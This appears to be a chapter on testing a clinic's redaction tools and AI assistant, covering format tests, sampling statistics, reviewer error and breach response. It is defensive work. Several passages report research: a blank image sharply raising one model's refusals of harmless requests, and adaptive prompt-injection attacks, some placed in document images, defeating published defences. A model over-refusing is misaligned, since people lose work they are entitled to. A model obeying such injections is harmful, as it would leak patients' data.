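The clinic's filters, redaction tool and assistant may each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. For example, the redaction tool may write a clean PDF while the upload service keeps sending the model a page image made before redaction. A test of the whole system feeds known content in and checks what comes out.

### The same content in every format

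A matched-format test presents the same facts in plain text, a PDF, a scan, a screenshot and a chart. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) applied this idea to moderation. It changes an input in a way that should not affect the verdict and counts any change in the verdict as an error. Its framework, OASIS, puts toxic text into images using 21 rules drawn from a study of 5,000 real picture messages. These images easily got past commercial moderation software.

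The clinic can do the same with records of invented patients. Suppose it prepares 200 identifiers and 200 harmless items that resemble them, saves them all in five formats, and gets these results:

| Format | Identifiers hidden, of 200 | Harmless items wrongly hidden, of 200 | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 194 | 4 | The detector |
| PDF exported from Word | 193 | 4 | Text extraction and reading order |
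| Scan | 176 | 9 | OCR |
| Screenshot | 168 | 11 | Resizing and small type |
| Chart | 131 | 6 | Slanted labels, and values shown only by bars |

Reporting only the overall rate of 86% would hide the weakness in charts. The detector did almost equally well on the plain text and the PDF, which gave it nearly the same words. It did much worse on the scan, where it received only the text that OCR had managed to read, so OCR is the likely cause of the drop.

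Since each identifier appears in every format, the clinic can compare results item by item. Say 20 identifiers were hidden in the PDF but not in the scan, and 3 in the scan but not in the PDF. If the formats were equally safe, each of these 23 would be equally likely to be hidden only in the PDF or only in the scan. Under that assumption, the exact McNemar test gives a probability of about 1 in 2,000 for a split at least this uneven.

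It is hard to predict whether a model will do worse with text or with images. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), most models became less accurate when the same text arrived as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared seven models in five input modes and attributed this drop mainly to models reasoning step by step less often when the input is visual. But in *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks succeeded 47% of the time when the harm was mainly in the text and 32% when it was mainly in the image.

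Attaching even a blank image can change whether a model refuses a request. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models harmless text requests with and without a blank white picture. The picture raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 12% to 63% on requests that only sounded dangerous, while refusals of plainly neutral requests stayed at 2%. It hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals on either kind of request. A matched test of an assistant therefore needs an extra version that pairs the text request with a blank image the same size as the real one. Without it, a tester could mistake the effect of attaching an image for the effect of the words in it.

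The same researchers found that their sample covered only two of the ten categories in the file, because they had taken the first 100 requests and the file was sorted by topic. They repeated the test with 30 requests from each category. They also ran all versions of a comparison in one session, because the models' answers varied even at the setting meant to make them most repeatable.

### Harmless twins

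A test also needs harmless items that look like the harmful ones, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. The model trained on SmuggleBench, for instance, caught far more disguised messages but also flagged more harmless images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) pairs harmful and harmless items by asking a model to describe images that contain either a dangerous instruction or an innocent one, such as how to make a cake.

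For redaction, a good twin looks like an identifier but isn't one. *RedactionBench* gives the example of the John Hancock Center, a building whose name contains a person's name. Numbers can also be mistaken for identifiers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) rechecked transcripts that a company had already redacted and judged that 93% of the supposed phone numbers were not personal data. It also found 201 messages with identifiers that the company's system had missed.

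*Morpheus* (2026), a test of redaction software for Greek medical notes, reports that the software removed 96.59% of 7,937 identifiers and damaged 2.82% of 6,747 pieces of clinical information that it should have preserved. A clinic needs both figures to decide whether the software is good enough, and it could accept them for internal research but reject them for publication.

### What a clean sample proves

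Before publishing, the clinic can have someone read a random sample of the finished pages. Suppose the reader checks 300 and finds no leak. If the true page leakage rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a rate above 1% would probably have shown up. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the general rule for surgeons who have not yet seen a complication. After n cases without one (for n above 30), the 95% upper limit on the risk is

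3 / n

In a release of 100,000 pages, a limit of 1% still permits 1,000 leaking pages:

| Leaking pages found among 300 | 95% upper limit on the rate | Leaking pages this permits in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2,600 |

Lowering the limit to 100 leaking pages takes a sample of 3,000 pages with no leaks. Lowering it to 10 takes a leak-free sample of about 26,000, a quarter of the release. Sampling can therefore reveal a bad process, but it can't show that a large release is free of leaks.

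The calculation also assumes that the reader notices every leak. If the reader spots only 80% of leaking pages, the limit after 300 apparently clean pages rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Drawing new samples until one passes weakens the test further. A release that leaks on 1% of pages has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. After a failed sample, the clinic should find and fix the cause before it draws a new one.

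Random samples are especially poor at finding rare layouts. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 pages use an old referral form with the patient's number in the margin, and the tool always misses that number. A random sample of 300 pages would contain none of these forms 86% of the time. It's better to group pages by layout, read every page in the small groups and take a separate sample from each large one.

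Document types can differ greatly in how often they contain identifiers. In a set of 1,800 pathology reports described in *Development and evaluation of an open source software tool for deidentification*, every report on an outside case contained an identifier, compared with 65% of in-house reports. Grouping documents does not help if the sample leaves out the rare groups. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* reports an audit of 400 Japanese patient records that found no obvious identifiers left. The sample covered only cancer types with at least 50 verifiable cases, so leaks outside it remain possible, as the paper notes.

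Software can extend the check to more pages. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested a tool that removes race-related information from case narratives before prosecutors decide on charges. A language model looked for missed redactions, people labelled a small sample, and the researchers used the sample to correct the model's errors. In its simplest form, the correction is

estimated rate = model's rate on all pages + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

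where a label is 1 for a leak and 0 for none. If the model flags 2% of all pages and the human labels in a random sample average half a percentage point higher than the model's, the estimate is 2.5%. The estimate has its own margin of error, which depends mostly on the size of the human sample.

The clinic should write down its acceptance rules before seeing any results. These numbers are examples for it to adjust:

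| What to test | Sample | Accept only if |
|---|---|---|
| Missed identifiers | 300 random pages, plus every page with a rare layout | No page leaks |
| Over-redaction | 1,000 harmless twins | The tool alters at most 30 |
| Differences between formats | 200 identifiers in each format | No format hides over 4 fewer than plain text |
| Assistant's permissions | Every forbidden action, attempted directly | The system blocks all of them |

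The system in the earlier example would fail the third rule on scans, screenshots and charts. The clinic could ban those formats until it has fixed the failures, and still release ordinary PDFs.

### A detector followed by a person

Many organisations have a person check the detector's work. Suppose the detector misses 5% of identifiers and the person catches 80% of those misses. If the errors are independent, the share left exposed is

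0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01

If one in a hundred critical identifiers got through, about 8% of pages would leak, assuming as many of these identifiers per page as in LeakageBench. To keep leaks below 1% of pages, the person would have to catch 98% of the misses.

More identifiers stay exposed if the detector and the person tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half of the detector's misses are in faint print, and the person catches 20% of those and still catches 80% of the rest. Then 2.5% of identifiers stay exposed, and about 20% of pages leak. The leak rate therefore depends on how often the person catches what this detector missed, which can be much lower than the person's average on all identifiers.

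*Morpheus* shows that a second layer of software adds little when it looks for the same familiar patterns as the first. The first layer failed to remove 271 identifiers completely, and 199 of these concerned institutions, mostly the hospital's own name in the letterhead. The second layer flagged both leaked phone numbers but none of the leftover institution names or fragments.

Using another language model as the second check has a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions,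 which is a reason to hide anything that any model flags rather than take a vote.

People also miss identifiers, mostly through inattention. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, every disagreement between clinicians arose because one had not noticed an identifier. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports that software found identifiers in 65 of 2,066 emergency notes that people had classed as anonymous.

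Redactions already on a page can also influence a reviewer. The 85 people in the *RedactionBench* study hid 89.4% of the items that clearly needed redaction. Some started from documents with partial or incorrect redactions, and those who started from better redactions tended to finish with better ones. The correlation was weak (0.16), but an expert's result should not have depended on the starting point. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* found that reviewers saved time when software marked identifiers first, but warns that a poor tool can lower quality and slow reviewers down.

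Reviewers can catch identifiers that automatic redaction misses. Two eye doctors who checked 480 automatically redacted notes for *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes* found ten remaining identifiers, including seven names of private clinics and two dates with typing errors. We can't calculate what share of the remaining identifiers they caught, because nobody knows how many they missed.

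The clinic can measure its reviewer's catch rate by secretly adding invented identifiers to the review queue, in the kinds of places where its detector fails, and removing them afterwards. If the reviewer finds 80 of 100, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

Two people who review the same pages separately provide another estimate, called capture-recapture, which *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses for product inspection. If one finds 40 leaks, the other 36, and 32 are the same, the estimated total is

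40 × 36 / 32 = 45

Together they found 44, so about one is still missing. This estimate again assumes that their errors are independent. If neither can read the faint print, the estimate leaves it out, so the result looks better than it is.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can keep changing an image until it gets past a detector, which doesn't happen when a phone number leaks by accident. A fixed set of attacks therefore measures how well a defence handles past attacks, and the developers may have used those same examples to build the defence.

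In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against harmful requests. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence they chose a method that keeps revising its attacks according to the results, and they checked the successes by hand. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and most now had rates above 90%:

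| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen for attacks | Not compared here | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens for attacks | Not compared here | 71% |

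On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

These are worst-case figures. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their attacks on the screening tools also used the tools' confidence scores, which an outsider might not receive. They still consider such tools useful against unsophisticated attacks. The tests used text, and the models are now old.

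A later study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found a smaller gap. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely got past. However, the study tested fixed attacks on 420 cases and adaptive attacks on 40 vulnerable cases, so part of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

Two studies from September 2026 extend this to images. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are less likely to obey an instruction in an image than the same instruction as text. Its defence therefore converts all outside text into pictures before the model reads it. With this defence, seven fixed attack templates had a 0% success rate on one benchmark against both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Adaptive attacks succeeded 17.8% and 10.7% of the time, respectively,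 compared with 100% and 98.2% when the outside content stayed as text.

The defence therefore helped those two models a lot, though less than the fixed test suggested. It barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, where pooled attacks in a banking test still succeeded in 97.8% of cases. It also gives no protection when the content is already an image, such as a scanned invoice.

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested instructions placed in document images. The success rate against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 6% with fixed attacks to 47% with adaptive ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but a buyer should ask whether any low success rate reported for them comes from fixed or adaptive attacks.

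Adaptive tests are expensive. The human part of the *Render Before Reading* study took seven experts 144 hours and cost about $20,000. A clinic can instead give a colleague a full description of the defences and a day to attack a copy of the system that contains only invented patients. The colleague should record attacks that only disturbed the model's answer separately from those that took control of it, as Liu and Lao do, and note how many attempts each success took.

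The clinic can also leave the model out of the test and assume an attacker already controls it. A tester sends forbidden tool calls directly, such as an email to an unknown address or a request for the full patient list, and the permission system should reject them all. This test takes little effort to run and repeat, and its result doesn't depend on how cleverly somebody words an attack.

### When to test again

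A test result applies only to the system that produced it. These changes call for a new test:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | The model reads small print or follows instructions that the old one ignored | Everything |
| New resizing library or image-detail setting | The model receives different pixels from those the filter checked | Scans, screenshots and hidden-instruction tests |
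| New OCR or text extraction tool | Words disappear or change order | Redaction in every format |
| New document template or scanner | Identifiers appear in untested places | Every page of the first batch, then a sample |
| New filter threshold or prompt | Fewer misses bring more false alarms, or the reverse | Harmful items and harmless twins together |
| New tool or permission for the assistant | Data gains another way out | Forbidden actions and adaptive attacks |

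Suppliers can also change a service without telling customers, so the clinic should run a small fixed set of test pages every month. Running the set several times at the start shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. Developers should not tune the system on this set. A few new pages each month will show whether the set still resembles the real documents.

Small tests can find important faults. *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* describes regular informal checks, over three years, of software that de-identifies mental health records. One check showed that the software did not recognise identifiers written in different formats, and the developers corrected this. A final test on 500 notes found a recall of 97.6%.

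### Logs that don't create another leak

Investigating a failure requires records, but a log full of page images would be a second collection of private data, often with weaker protection than the first. The clinic can usually manage with these entries:

- a random file number, the page number and the time
- the versions and settings of the model, OCR engine, resizing library and filter
- the image's dimensions before and after resizing
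- the type and position of each finding, without the words
- each decision, and who or what made it
- each tool call the assistant attempted, with the recipient's number in the clinic's own list.

The log should leave out page images, thumbnails, OCR text, prompts and answers. Developers often forget that error reports and support tickets can store these automatically. Replacing a six-digit patient number with its hash doesn't protect it, because anyone can compute the hashes of all one million possible numbers and look for a match.

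The original image and its link to the random file number can stay in the patient record system, where the clinic already controls access. If a reviewer needs to keep a failed page as evidence, it should go into a restricted folder with a deletion date. The log still needs access limits, since the position and width of a redaction box can help someone guess the name underneath.

### Reporting and withdrawing a bad file

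Staff and readers need one obvious address for reporting a leak, and the person who reads it needs the authority to take a file offline immediately. Waiting to confirm every detail gives others more time to download it. The clinic can then proceed in this order:

1. Withdraw the file and every copy it controls, including previews, cached pages and entries in search indexes. If an assistant sent the data, turn off its tools and cancel its credentials as well.
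2. Keep one restricted copy of the file and the relevant logs, so that the investigation doesn't depend on memory.
3. Use the logs to find other files with the same template, software version or settings, and withdraw those that may have the same fault.
4. Ask recipients, search engines and public archives to delete their copies, and record who agrees.
5. Work out whose data leaked, and notify them and the authorities where the law requires it.
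6. Correct the cause, repeat the tests and only then publish a replacement.

The GDPR, as adopted in 2016, normally requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours, so the clinic should check the current text. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. HIPAA requires American healthcare providers to notify patients no later than 60 days after discovering a breach.

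Replacing a file can draw attention to the mistake. Anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one, as DW did with the Epstein files, and find what the publisher wanted to hide. The clinic should try to reach the people affected before it posts the corrected version. It should also rebuild the failed page with invented details and add it to the monthly test set, so that the tests catch the fault if a later update brings it back.
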